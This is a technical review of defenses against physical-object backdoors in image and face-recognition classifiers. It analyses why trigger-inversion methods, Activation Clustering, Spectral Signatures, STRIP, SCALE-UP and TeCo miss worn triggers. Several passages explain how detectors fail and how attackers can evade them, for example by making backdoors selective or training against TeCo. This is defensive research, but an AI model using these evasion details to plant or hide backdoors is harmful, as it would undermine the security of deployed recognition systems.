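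Across eight attacks, from patches to filters to WaNet, and two image collections, the triggers that UNICORN recovered fooled the models 95.6% of the time on average. This figure is not a detection rate, because a recovered pattern can work well even in a clean model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on adapted versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and the resulting patterns succeeded more than 99% of the time in the clean model and in all four backdoored ones.

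The eight attacks in UNICORN's experiments are all edits to image files, and two of its constraints suit worn objects poorly. A bandana visibly changes a photograph, so an accurate reconstruction could fail the requirement that the image look similar to the original. The formula also assumes one mask and one pattern. UNICORN would need to find a representation in which a bandana looks the same from every angle and in every light, and none of its experiments required that.

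BEAGLE needs a few triggered inputs that someone has already caught, ten per attack in the experiments. It splits each image into a clean picture and a trigger, groups similar triggers, and builds a scanner for that general type of backdoor. The scanner can then inspect other models with different triggers of the same type. Reusing the recovered triggers directly worked less well, with an accuracy of 0.60 on ordinary patches compared with 0.98 for the full method.

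This could help a company that has caught an intruder on camera, and photographs of a real object might show a scanner how the object's appearance varies. But Cheng and colleagues did not test photographs of real objects, and their method cannot help until the first attack is discovered.

DeBackdoor, a 2025 scanner, has a related limit because it searches predefined trigger templates, using only a model's outputs. When *Checkerboard* ran it on its own backdoor, the best trigger it found succeeded 7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on the larger photographs, below the typical alarm threshold of 90%.

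### Searching among real accessories

Raj and colleagues narrowed the problem to objects a person could plausibly wear. Their article appeared online in June 2025, but the ICIP conference accepted it in 2021, so the method dates from the same year as Wenger and colleagues' face study.

The method begins with an ordinary inversion. For each possible target label *t*, it looks for a change *v* to add to every clean photograph that minimizes the average of

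loss(*f*(*x* + *v*), *t*) + λ₁ · TV(*v*) + λ₂ · |*v*|

Total variation (TV) measures how much neighboring pixels differ, so the TV term favors smooth patches with few edges. The last term discourages changes spread over the whole image. The search uses 200 clean photographs and produces a rough colored shape that nobody could wear.

The next stage looks for a real object that resembles this shape. The team collected pictures of 50 accessories from the internet: sunglasses, hats, bow ties, fake moustaches and masks in various colors. Their program slides each picture over the rough shape at several sizes and finds the position where the pixels match best. It then pastes the accessory there on clean faces and counts how often the model predicts *t*. The accessory with the highest count is the suspected trigger. If it makes the model predict *t* on more than 80% of faces for any label *t*, the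 method classifies the model as backdoored.

To test the search, Raj and colleagues trained 50 models on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Each model had a different accessory as its trigger and 500 poisoned images, less than 0.1% of the training set. The backdoors succeeded 99% of the time on average. The defender's collection contained accessories similar to the attacker's but never identical, for example a different model of red sunglasses. Ten more models had backdoors that required two accessories at once, such as a hat and a bow tie.

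The baseline was a brute-force search that pasted every candidate at many positions and sizes, without using the rough shape as a guide. The table compares it with the full method and with a version that leaves out the smoothness term. According to Raj and colleagues, leaving out that term is equivalent to running Neural Cleanse and then searching the accessories.

| Test | Measure | Full method | Without smoothness term | Brute force |
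|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accessory, 50 candidates | Right type and color among the top five | 74% | 66% | 56% |
| One accessory, 50 candidates | Found an object that fools the model over 80% of the time | 92% | 86% | 82% |
| One accessory, 151 candidates | Right type and color among the top five | 68% | 60% | 38% |
| One accessory, 151 candidates | Found an object that fools the model over 80% of the time | 96% | 96% | 84% |
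| Two accessories together | Right type and color among the top five | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Two accessories together | Found objects that fool the model over 80% of the time | 80% | 50% | 10% |

The rough shape is clearly useful. Its advantage over brute force grows when the team adds 101 unrelated objects to the collection, and it is largest when the trigger is a pair of accessories. The version equivalent to Neural Cleanse also does reasonably well, so a pixel search can recover useful information about an accessory even when the accessory is too large to be detected by mask size. Scoring a model by how effectively a real object makes it misclassify avoids relying on mask size.

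But Raj and colleagues pasted the accessories in digitally, both to poison the models and to test them, instead of using photographs of people wearing them. The face images were already aligned, with the eyes in roughly the same place in every picture. A pasted pair of sunglasses therefore had nearly the same pixels in nearly the same place each time, so the assumptions that real sunglasses violate mostly held.

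The method also identifies the trigger more convincingly than it detects backdoored models, since it wrongly flagged half of the clean models. Its detection rate on ten models is 0.94 because it is averaged over ten repetitions of the test. The clean models also had an internal layer of a nonstandard size, so the AUROC may partly reflect differences between the networks that are unrelated to backdoors.

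### Trying on hats and scarves

In 92% of the single-accessory tests, Raj and colleagues found an object that set off the backdoor, but in only 74% did they find the one the attacker had used. Some of the models evidently responded to other accessories too. Wenger and colleagues also saw this with real accessories, when hats and headbands set off the bandana backdoor.

The door-camera check with winter hats could be extended to scarves, masks and glasses and made into a systematic test. It needs no inversion and no access to the model's weights or training data. A clean model that struggles with covered faces should return a variety of wrong names, whereas a backdoored one should keep returning the same wrong name. Because the test uses real objects, changes in their appearance are not an obstacle. The defender doesn't need the attacker's object, only something the model confuses with it.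 Wenger and colleagues note that false activations could make a model's owner suspicious, but they did not turn this into a defense.

Even the more selective sunglasses backdoor might be detectable. It responded to the 26 accessories about 20% of the time, so if a colleague who is not the target posed once in each, the model would give the same wrong name for about five of the photographs. But masks and scarves hide much of the face, and Wenger and colleagues do not report how often clean models misidentify people wearing these accessories. A careful tester would therefore run the same photographs through a model known to be clean.

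How well the test works depends on what else is in the training data. The sunglasses backdoor was selective only because three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. When the team removed those three people and retrained the model, the average for the 26 accessories rose from about 20% to above 50%.

A large collection of faces probably includes many people in glasses, hats and scarves, so a backdoor trained on it may respond only to the attacker's particular object. This would fit the result of Chen and colleagues, whose backdoor responded only to the attacker's own glasses. Testing with everyday objects is therefore probably most useful for models trained on a small or uniform set of photographs, such as a company's staff pictures.

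An attacker can also deliberately make a backdoor more selective by adding correctly labeled photographs of similar objects to the training set, as Wenger and colleagues did with other bandanas, but this requires collecting and inserting more photographs. Even a defense that tests only some objects would therefore make an attack harder, though a model that passes could still respond to an object nobody thought to try.

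## Why do activation clustering and spectral signatures leave poisoned photographs in the data?

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both train a model on the suspect data and look for images that receive their label for an unusual reason. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, neither caught more than 54% of the poisoned photographs for any object, although both methods make no assumption about a trigger's size, position or colors, which should help with worn objects.

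According to the team, both filters miss poisoned photographs because a real object resembles things the model has already learned from clean photographs. The group sizes in their training data point to another possible reason. Poisoned photographs outnumbered clean ones under the target label, and the filters may also have failed because they rely on clean photographs being the majority.

### Splitting each label into two clusters

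A model can give two images the same label for different reasons. In the traffic-sign test of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, the model recognizes a real speed-limit sign by that sign's own features, but labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because it detects a stop sign with a Post-it note. Activation Clustering looks for this difference in the last hidden layer before the output, using the layer's activations, which are the values its neurons produce for an image.

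The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records these activations for every training image. For each label separately, independent component analysis compresses them to ten numbers per image, because distances become less informative in thousands of dimensions. The 2-means algorithm then divides the label's images into two clusters. It places two centers, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each center to the average position of its images, and repeats the last two steps.

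2-means returns two clusters even when a label contains no poison, so the defender needs a rule for judging them. The simplest rule uses cluster size. When Chen, Carvalho and colleagues poisoned 15% of a label, the clusters almost always held 15% and 85% of the images, whereas clean labels split more evenly, with 30% to 70% the most uneven split. A defender who expects at most a certain share of poison can therefore flag any cluster smaller than that share. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), which tested the method on malware classifiers, its implementation flags any cluster below 35% of a label.

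Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer images lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score suggests that the label contains two groups, and the defender then treats the smaller one as poison. Most of the ten poisoned labels scored at least 0.15 and no clean label scored above 0.11, but two poisoned labels scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

In the original experiments, exclusionary reclassification was the most reliable way to decide whether a cluster was poisoned. For each suspect cluster, the defender trains a new model on the rest of the data and uses it to classify the cluster's images. The new model mostly gives clean images the label they already had, but it assigns poisoned images to their true class. If it assigns more of the cluster's images to one other class than to their existing label, the cluster counts as poisoned.

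Activation clustering still worked when the images within a label varied. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The clustering sorted 99.9% of the images correctly.

### Scoring images by their distance from the average

Spectral Signatures also compares images that share a label, but it gives each image a score instead of dividing them into groups. Tran and colleagues take the model's internal representation *r* of each image from one of its later layers and subtract the label's average representation, *r̄*. They then find the direction *v* along which the representations vary most, called the top singular vector. The score of image *i* is

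score(*i*) = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)²

so an image scores high if it lies far from the average along that direction. The filter deletes the highest-scoring images, up to its limit of 1.5 times the expected share of poison.

If a share ε of the label's images is poisoned and the average clean and poisoned representations are a distance *d* apart, the overall average lies ε*d* from the clean average and (1 − ε)*d* from the poisoned one. When 10% of the images are poisoned, the poisoned average is nine times as far from the overall average as the clean average is. The score is the squared distance from the overall average along *v*, so a typical poisoned image scores about 81 times as high as a typical clean one, provided that *v* points from one group to the other and both groups are compact.

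Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups if ε is below one half and

*d*² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. There is then a threshold that fewer than a share ε of the clean images exceed and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones fall below. With 10% poison, *d* has to be at least 7.7σ, and with 5%, about 11σ. They call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary, but the condition shows what the method needs: a large gap between the groups, little variation within each, and a minority of poison.

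The spectral signatures method did not work when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to pixels, even with the trigger always in the same place. Training has to amplify the trigger first. As with activation clustering, variety among the images in a label was not a problem in itself, since the method still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one "pets" label.

### Do worn objects resemble clean features?

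Wenger and colleagues argue that training does not separate poisoned photographs from clean ones when the trigger is a real object. They found that photographs with and without the object activate many of the same neurons, and suggest this is because real objects may already lie in the "feature space" of clean images. A model trained on many faces has probably already learned to represent hats, glasses and marks on skin, but not a colored square in the corner of the image.

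The study's evidence is the correlation between the activations for clean and triggered photographs, where 1 means the two patterns match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Its supplementary materials give this correlation for two layers of a VGG16 model. The convolutional layer detects visual features, and the fully connected layer combines them.

| Object | Last convolutional layer | Last fully connected layer |
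|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Bandana | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| White tape | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Dots | 0.86 | 0.68 |

If overlap caused the failure, the filters should do best on the objects with the lowest correlations, but they did not. Sunglasses have the lowest correlation in both layers, yet Activation Clustering caught 47% of those photographs, in the middle of its range for the six objects, and Spectral Signatures caught 41%, its joint lowest rate. This is weak evidence against the overlap explanation because the differences between objects are small compared with the variation between target labels.

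The correlations are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Wenger and colleagues write that digital triggers do not share this property, but they give no correlation for a digital trigger or for clean photographs of two different volunteers. The latter would show whether 0.68 is high.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures could still detect poisoned photographs whose activations correlate highly with those of clean ones. If ten of a layer's 1,000 neurons respond strongly to the trigger and the other 990 behave as usual, the overall patterns can match closely while those ten neurons separate the two groups. Both methods are designed to find that kind of difference.

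It is also unclear which models the correlations come from. The caption mentions one VGG16 model "with a sunglasses backdoor". If all six columns come from that model, the other five objects were not triggers in it, so their correlations are not evidence about models where they were triggers. The convolutional layer's correlations may not reflect a backdoor, because the team retrained only the last two layers. If these were the fully connected layer and the new output layer, poisoning did not change the convolutional layer, and its correlations only show how the original network responds to a partly covered face.

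*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) does show that overlap between clean and poisoned images can defeat a filter. The attacker hid 100 poisoned images among about 800 under the target label. Spectral Signatures flagged 135 images, and in most tests none of them was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which label to examine. They attribute this to the small distance between the clean and poisoned images in the model's representations.

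*FaceHack* (2020) is closer to the case of worn objects because its triggers were facial characteristics, such as arched eyebrows. The scores of clean and poisoned images were hard to separate for every trigger except a slightly open mouth. Arched eyebrows are common in ordinary photographs, so this result fits Wenger and colleagues' explanation.

### Poison was the majority under the target label

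The other explanation is an inference from the numbers that Wenger and colleagues publish. They do not discuss it themselves.

With 428 clean training photographs and an injection rate of 25%, the target label held about 186 images, of which 143 (77%) were poisoned and an average of 43 were clean.

This is an average, but poisoned photographs should have been the majority whichever volunteer was the target. According to the paper, each volunteer had at least 40 clean photographs. In the most uneven split this allows, nine volunteers have 40 each and the tenth has 175, of which 140 would go into the training set, slightly fewer than the 143 poisoned photographs.

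About 14 of the 143 poisoned photographs may show the target volunteer wearing the object and so be correctly labeled. The clean models gave the target label to 10% of the triggered test photographs, which suggests the team did not leave out the target volunteer's pictures. Without these 14, the mislabeled photographs would still make up about 69% of the photographs under an average target label.

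When most of a label's photographs are poisoned, Activation Clustering's size rule can delete the clean ones instead. If 2-means separated the two groups perfectly, the smaller cluster would contain the 43 clean photographs, which make up 23% of the label. That is below the 35% limit, so the filter would delete them and keep every poisoned photograph. The silhouette rule would have the same result because it also treats the smaller cluster as the poison.

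Exclusionary reclassification does not depend on cluster size, but it could also mislead a defender here. If the defender removed the clean cluster, every remaining photograph under the label would show the trigger object. A new model would have no correctly labeled example of the target volunteer's uncovered face, so it would probably assign the removed photographs to other people, and the rule would flag them as poisoned.

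Spectral Signatures has the same problem. With 77% poison, the overall average is more than three times as far from the clean group as from the poisoned group. A typical clean photograph would therefore score about 11 times as high as a poisoned one, and the filter would delete the clean photographs first.

### Does the reversal fit the published results?

The reversal fits the results for Activation Clustering fairly well. Wenger and colleagues report a false positive rate of 58% to 74%, but they don't say which rule they used or which clean photographs the rate covers. If they flagged the smaller cluster under each label, they flagged at most half of the photographs under the nine labels without poison. Even if they also flagged every clean photograph under the target label, the rate over all 428 clean photographs would be at most 55%, which is below the reported range.

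A rate of 58% or more would therefore have to cover only the target label. Most of that label's clean photographs would then be in the smaller cluster, which is unlikely to happen repeatedly unless clean and poisoned photographs produce different activations. In that case, the method partly separated the two kinds of photographs but deleted the wrong cluster.

This argument depends on the size rule, since exclusionary reclassification can flag both clusters. The miss rates also differ between the text, which gives 35% to 76%, and the table, whose averages imply 46% to 59%, so the two may describe different sets of models.

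*Natural Backdoor Datasets* provides a second test, using objects already present in public photographs as triggers. Most of its experiments had ten classes with at least 250 clean images each and an injection rate of 20%. If the classes had equal numbers of clean images, about 71% of the target label was poisoned. Activation Clustering flagged only 9.7% of the poisoned images on average. The size rule would produce a rate this low if the smaller cluster contained most of the clean images, which made up the other 29% of the label. The paper does not report how many clean images the filter flagged, which would show whether this happened.

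A complete reversal explains the Spectral Signatures results less well. If the defender's estimate was 25%, the filter deleted about 70 of the 186 photographs under the target label. With a complete reversal, those would include all 43 clean photographs and only 27 poisoned ones, a detection rate of 19%. The actual rate was 41% to 45%, which a complete reversal could produce only if the filter deleted 55% to 58% of the photographs under the label.

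The setting may well have been higher than 25%. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, by some of the same researchers, Spectral Signatures caught 65% of the poisoned images. To do so, it must have deleted at least 46% of the label's images, far more than the 30% it would have deleted if the estimate had equaled the injection rate. Deleting that many images at random would catch at least 46% of the poisoned ones on average, compared with the 65% that Spectral Signatures caught. Deleting the flagged images and retraining lowered the attack success rate by only 4%.

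The variety of faces may explain why the reversal was incomplete. The clean photographs under the target label show one person, but the poisoned ones show up to ten. The direction of greatest variation may then separate one face from another instead of separating photographs with the object from those without it, which would leave poisoned photographs on both sides of the average. 2-means could also split the photographs by face. In the original experiments, Tran and colleagues drew the poison for each backdoor from one class, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues drew it from at most three in most of their tests of mixed labels. Wenger and colleagues do not publish the clusters or scores that would show whether this happened.

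### The filters miss digital triggers too

If the share of poison matters more than the type of trigger, the filters should also miss images with digital triggers when those images make up most of a label. Pandey and Ye provide a rough test. They ran both filters on models with a white 3 × 3 pixel square as the trigger, before reducing the precision of any weights, and neither filter detected a backdoor.

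Pandey and Ye poisoned 10% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, between 50% and 53% of the images with the target label would then be poisoned, depending on whether they also drew poison from the target class. On their traffic-sign data, which has 43 classes, the share would be above 80% for a class of average size. They attribute the failures to settings they had not tuned. They also tested only whether each model had a backdoor, and two other defenses missed the same square trigger, so the share of poison is not the only possible cause.

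The filters can fail on digital triggers even when poisoned examples are a minority. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tested both filters on several digital triggers, one at a time. Their version of Activation Clustering deletes the smaller cluster if it finds a backdoor, and their version of Spectral Signatures always deletes the 15% of examples in each label with the highest scores. The table gives the attack success rates for some of these triggers after filtering and retraining.

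| Trigger and data | No filter | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 86.9% | 88.6% |
| Single pixel, CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 54.6% | 1.3% |
| Blended random noise, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| Frequency pattern, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Small patch, traffic signs | 90.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Blended random noise, traffic signs | 98.5% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

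The seven attacks that Alex and colleagues prepared for CIFAR-10 together poisoned about 8% of the images, so a typical attack used several hundred, far fewer than the 5,000 clean images under its target label. Yet both filters failed against the small patch on CIFAR-10, the kind of trigger they were designed for, while both removed images with the same kind of patch from the traffic-sign data. These uneven results suggest that the near-perfect rates in the original papers were a poor guide to how the filters perform on other data.

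Both defenses also missed many poisoned images in other tests. *PiDAn* (2022) found that Spectral Signatures removed less than 50% of the poisoned images from a large collection of everyday photographs and less than 30% from a set of traffic signs. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022), Activation Clustering flagged every clean image under the target label and missed 57% of the poisoned ones. Wenger and colleagues saw the same pattern with worn objects, but the trigger in this test could not be photographed. A detection rate of around 40% is therefore not specific to worn objects.

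Running both filters together would not solve the problem. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) presents a method for medical images that can require both filters to agree before it flags an image, but according to the paper, this cannot catch more poison than either filter alone. The method also keeps the smaller-cluster rule with the 35% limit, so it too would fail when poisoned images are the majority. There is little evidence on how newer filters perform when the triggers are real objects. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024) found that representative defenses do not easily stop physical backdoors, but its poisoned images keep their correct labels, which is a different problem for a filter.

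### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out which explanation is right, someone could vary the trigger and the share of poisoned photographs independently, using the same photographs and model. The explanations predict the same result for two of the four combinations of trigger and share, and different results for the other two.

| Trigger | Poison is a minority of the label | Poison is a majority of the label |
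|---|---|---|
| Digital square | Both predict that the filters work | Filters fail only if the share is the cause |
| Real object | Filters fail only if overlap is the cause | Both predict failure, as Wenger and colleagues found |

If both causes matter, the filters would fail in three of the four cases. The experimenter would also have to report how many clean images each filter deleted under the target label, because they could not tell a reversed filter from a random one by the detection rate alone.

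The face photographs are not well suited to this experiment. The target label would need about 286 clean photographs for 143 poisoned ones to make up a third of it, and the average volunteer has only 43. Using fewer poisoned photographs would weaken the backdoor.

The team's smaller data set of everyday items, with a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger, is more promising. It has nine classes with 120 clean images each, and according to the supplementary materials, attack success levels off once the injection rate passes 5%. At that rate, the target label has about 57 poisoned images and 120 clean ones, so the poisoned share is 32%, within the range that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested. At a 20% injection rate, the poisoned share would be 69%. This one data set could therefore supply both real-object cases.

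However, the clean images in that set come from a public collection, while the team took the poisoned ones in their own surroundings. A filter might therefore separate the two groups by background or camera instead of by the sticker. To rule this out, the experimenter would need new photographs of the same mugs and backpacks without the sticker. The digital square could be added to these photographs too.

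## Why do input-perturbation tests let triggered photographs through?

STRIP, the run-time test that Wenger and colleagues tried, missed most of the photographs with a real trigger. They attribute this to STRIP's blending of two pictures, which makes a real object harder to see. The scoring formula may also contribute, because STRIP flags a photograph only when the trigger dominates most of the blended pictures.

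### How STRIP scores a photograph

A backdoor that works on any face has an unusually strong effect on the model, which STRIP tries to detect. It blends copies of the incoming photograph with different clean images chosen at random and runs each blend through the model. If the photograph is clean, the predictions should vary from blend to blend. If it contains a trigger, the model should keep predicting the target label, whatever the other image shows.

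Gao and colleagues measure the confusion as entropy. For blended copy *n*, the model returns a probability *y*ᵢ for each class *i*, and the entropy of that copy is

*H*ₙ = −Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all classes. The photograph's score *H* is the average of *H*ₙ over all the copies, and STRIP flags the photograph if *H* is at or below a threshold. With ten classes, the score is about 0 bits if the model is certain of the target label in every copy. It is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if the model always spreads its probability evenly over the ten classes.

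The defender can set the threshold without seeing a triggered photograph. They score a collection of clean images, assume the scores follow a normal distribution, and choose a false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, clean images scored 0.97 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27 bits. Gao and colleagues report 0.28 because they used unrounded figures.

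The table applies that threshold to some imaginary photographs, with 100 blended copies of each.

| Model's answers to the blended copies | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the target label in all 100 | 0 bits | Flagged |
| 90% sure of the target label in all 100, the rest spread evenly | 0.79 bits | Passes |
| Certain of the target label in 70, as unsure as for a typical clean image in 30 | 0.29 bits | Passes |
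| Certain in all 100, but of different classes | 0 bits | Flagged |
| Evenly spread over ten classes in all 100 | 3.32 bits | Passes |

A trigger can therefore activate the backdoor every time and still pass the test if 30 of the 100 blends hide it. Wenger and colleagues allowed a 5% false positive rate, which would raise the CIFAR-10 threshold to about 0.48 bits. Even at that threshold, a trigger that worked in only half the blends would pass.

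Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but it measures how unsure the model is about each copy separately. A photograph whose copies get many different answers therefore still has a low score if the model is confident in each one.

### Blending one face with another

According to Wenger and colleagues, STRIP works on digital triggers because their distinctive patterns and intense pixels remain visible after blending. Physical triggers fade when blended, so the model's predictions vary as they would for a clean photograph.

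Suppose STRIP averages two pictures equally, with brightness running from 0 to 255. A white square (255) on a dark background (50) differs from its surroundings by 205 before blending and by about 102 afterward. A tattoo line (110) on skin (170) differs by 60 before and 30 afterward. A dark eyebrow (60) on the same skin in the other photograph still differs by 55 after blending, so it stands out more than the tattoo. The white square is also likely to sit in a corner, where the other photograph shows only background, while a worn object overlaps the second face.

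STRIP did worst on the two tattoos and better on the larger or plainer objects, which partly fits this account. *FaceHack* found something similar with changes to the face itself. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught 20% of the triggers based on arched eyebrows or narrowed eyes and none of those based on photo filters.

Faintness alone cannot explain these misses, though, because STRIP can detect digital triggers that are almost invisible. Gao and colleagues trained models on a trigger that was up to 90% transparent, and STRIP missed only 0.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%, even though blending must have made the trigger fainter still.

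The difference may come from training. The transparent trigger was equally faint in every poisoned image, so the model learned to respond to a weak signal. A model trained on photographs of a real tattoo has seen it only at full strength and also has to handle changes in angle and position, so it may not recognize the tattoo at half the usual contrast. Counting how often blended photographs of each object still receive the target label would test this. Wenger and colleagues state that the labels vary but give no counts.

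### When the model is too sure of clean pictures

STRIP also needs the model's predictions on blended clean images to be uncertain. If they stay confident, clean photographs score close to zero, so the threshold has to be close to zero too. A triggered photograph then passes unless the predictions are almost perfectly certain for nearly every blended copy.

Gao and colleagues came closest to this problem with handwritten digits, where clean images averaged only 0.196 bits of entropy. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the inputs with a small square trigger. At a rate of 0.05%, the calculated threshold was negative, and since entropy cannot be negative, STRIP could not have flagged any input.

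The face models of Wenger and colleagues may also have been overconfident on blended images. A model trained to recognize only ten people, and nearly always correct, might confidently classify a blend of two faces as one of the two. The paper reports detection rates but not entropies, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from overconfident models and how much from trigger objects fading in the blends.

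### Digital triggers that also pass STRIP

STRIP relies on a trigger working on every image, and an attacker can avoid this even with a digital trigger. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a digital trigger that works only on images from one class. STRIP's AUROC fell from 0.989 for an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10 to 0.617 for this trigger. Similarly, if a backdoored face-recognition system at an office door responded to sunglasses only on certain employees, blending in pictures of other people could weaken the trigger's effect, and STRIP could miss it.

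STRIP's results on ordinary patches vary too. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) also tested STRIP on a fixed patch on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.79 with one network and 0.74 with another. STRIP's original near-perfect results therefore depended partly on the model and the settings.

Pandey and Ye report that STRIP failed to detect models with a white square as the trigger, but this is weak evidence against the defense. STRIP detects triggered inputs, but they used it to judge whole models. Under their published protocol, each defense received only the model and clean images, so STRIP may never have received a triggered input.

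### Multiplying the pixels

SCALE-UP, Guo and colleagues' method, also looks for predictions that are too stable, but it needs neither a second picture nor the model's probabilities. It makes five copies of the image and multiplies their pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 respectively. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and anything above 1 becomes 1. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, and a high score suggests a trigger. For example, if four copies still receive the chief executive's name, the score is 0.8.

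Some clean classes are also stable under this treatment. If the defender has clean images of every class, SCALE-UP can adjust for this using the mean and standard deviation of each class's scores. When Guo and colleagues made this adjustment with 100 images per class, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.928 to 0.933. The check made prediction only about 5% slower because the five altered images can go through the model together.

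The method assumes the model has overfitted the trigger, meaning it responds to the trigger even in an image unlike any in its training set. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. In practice, they poisoned 5% to 10% of the data. They warn that detection may degrade sharply if the attack success rate is low.

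They also tested an attack they call PhysicalBA, which makes SCALE-UP appear to work on physical triggers. The table gives their AUROCs for STRIP and for SCALE-UP without clean images.

| Trigger | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, Tiny ImageNet | SCALE-UP, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.936 |
| "PhysicalBA" patch | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
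| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.501 | 0.943 |
| Invisible pattern that differs between images | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.948 |

The "physical" trigger must have been a patch edited into the image files, not an object in front of a camera, because CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are public collections of images only 32 and 64 pixels wide. The attack comes from Li and colleagues, whose paper on backdoors in the physical world considers triggers that change position or appearance between training and use. Guo and colleagues trained the model for this attack with data augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training images, but did not use augmentation for the other attacks. The test therefore covers a digital patch that the model has learned to recognize in several versions.

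STRIP had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97 on the "physical" patch, almost the same as on a fixed patch, yet it missed most of the photographs of people wearing real triggers. SCALE-UP's similar scores are therefore no reason to expect it to do better on a real object such as a bandana.

Judging by the arithmetic, SCALE-UP's success with worn objects would depend on their color. Multiplying pixel values by 3 turns every value above one third into full brightness. White tape (0.9) and fairly light skin (0.6) would both become white, and the tape would vanish into the face. Black sunglasses (0.05) would reach only 0.55 even when multiplied by 11, so they would still show against the whitened face. The model might then keep giving the target label, and SCALE-UP would catch the sunglasses but miss the tape. The experiments in *SCALE-UP* did not test this.

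Guo and colleagues found that their method can also fail on simple tasks, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. They suspect that models overfit the clean images in these uniform data sets, so predictions for clean images also stay the same after the multiplication. A face model for ten people, trained on only about 43 clean photographs of each, might have the same problem.

### Comparing different kinds of damage

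TeCo, a method by Liu and colleagues, checks whether an image's predicted label holds up unevenly across kinds of damage, rather than whether it stays stable. They found that clean images lose their correct labels at similar rates under most kinds of damage, whereas a trigger may withstand one kind and fail under another.

The test applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, one at a time and at five increasing strengths. For each kind, it records the strength at which the model's answer first changes, or 6 if the answer never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. For example, with only five kinds of corruption, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, a standard deviation of 0.63. A triggered image might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, a standard deviation of 2.45, which would be suspicious. The method needs only the model's final answers, but it can require running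 the model on up to 75 altered copies of each image.

TeCo's average AUROC was 0.94 over seven attacks, five data sets and several network types. All seven attacks used digital triggers, including patches, blended patterns, warping and patterns that differ between images. A defender with no data for choosing a threshold could use the fixed value of 1 that Liu and colleagues suggest. At that threshold, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly on average, an error rate far too high for controlling an office door.

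The TeCo paper includes no photographs of worn triggers, but the sunglasses and bandana backdoors of Wenger and colleagues kept working under blur, compression and noise. If a worn trigger survived every kind of corruption, TeCo would record a 6 each time, the standard deviation would be 0, and TeCo would classify the photograph as clean.

For some of the smaller objects, the attack success rate fell roughly in step with the model's accuracy on clean faces. Their triggered photographs might therefore show the same even pattern as clean ones, in which case TeCo would miss them too. This reasoning covers only three kinds of image damage, and photographs with an object worn as a trigger might respond unevenly to the others.

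An attacker who knows about TeCo can also train against it. Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the backdoor's training so that corruption would affect the model's predictions on triggered and clean images similarly. For a patch trigger, TeCo's AUROC dropped from 0.91 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but the attack success rate also fell, from 95% to between 30% and 74%.

Abbasi and colleagues note that triggers able to withstand image transformations can get past run-time tests. The effect depends on the test. STRIP and SCALE-UP rely on the trigger surviving their alterations, TeCo relies on it surviving some alterations but not others, and defenses that shift or shrink the image are meant to break it.

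### Finding the suspicious part of the picture

A defender can find the region of a photograph that determined the model's answer and check whether it has too much influence, instead of altering the whole photograph. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a test of this kind, designed for attacks that work on any picture and are confined to a small, connected part of it.

SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to make a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. It subtracts the heat maps for other likely answers to remove ordinary features such as the face. It then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many change to the suspicious label.

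A large harmless object could also change many answers by covering the parts of the image the model relies on. SentiNet therefore pastes random noise of the same shape onto the clean images and records the model's confidence. A trigger should change the answer, while noise in the same place should have little effect. The method learns the normal range from clean images and flags photographs outside it.

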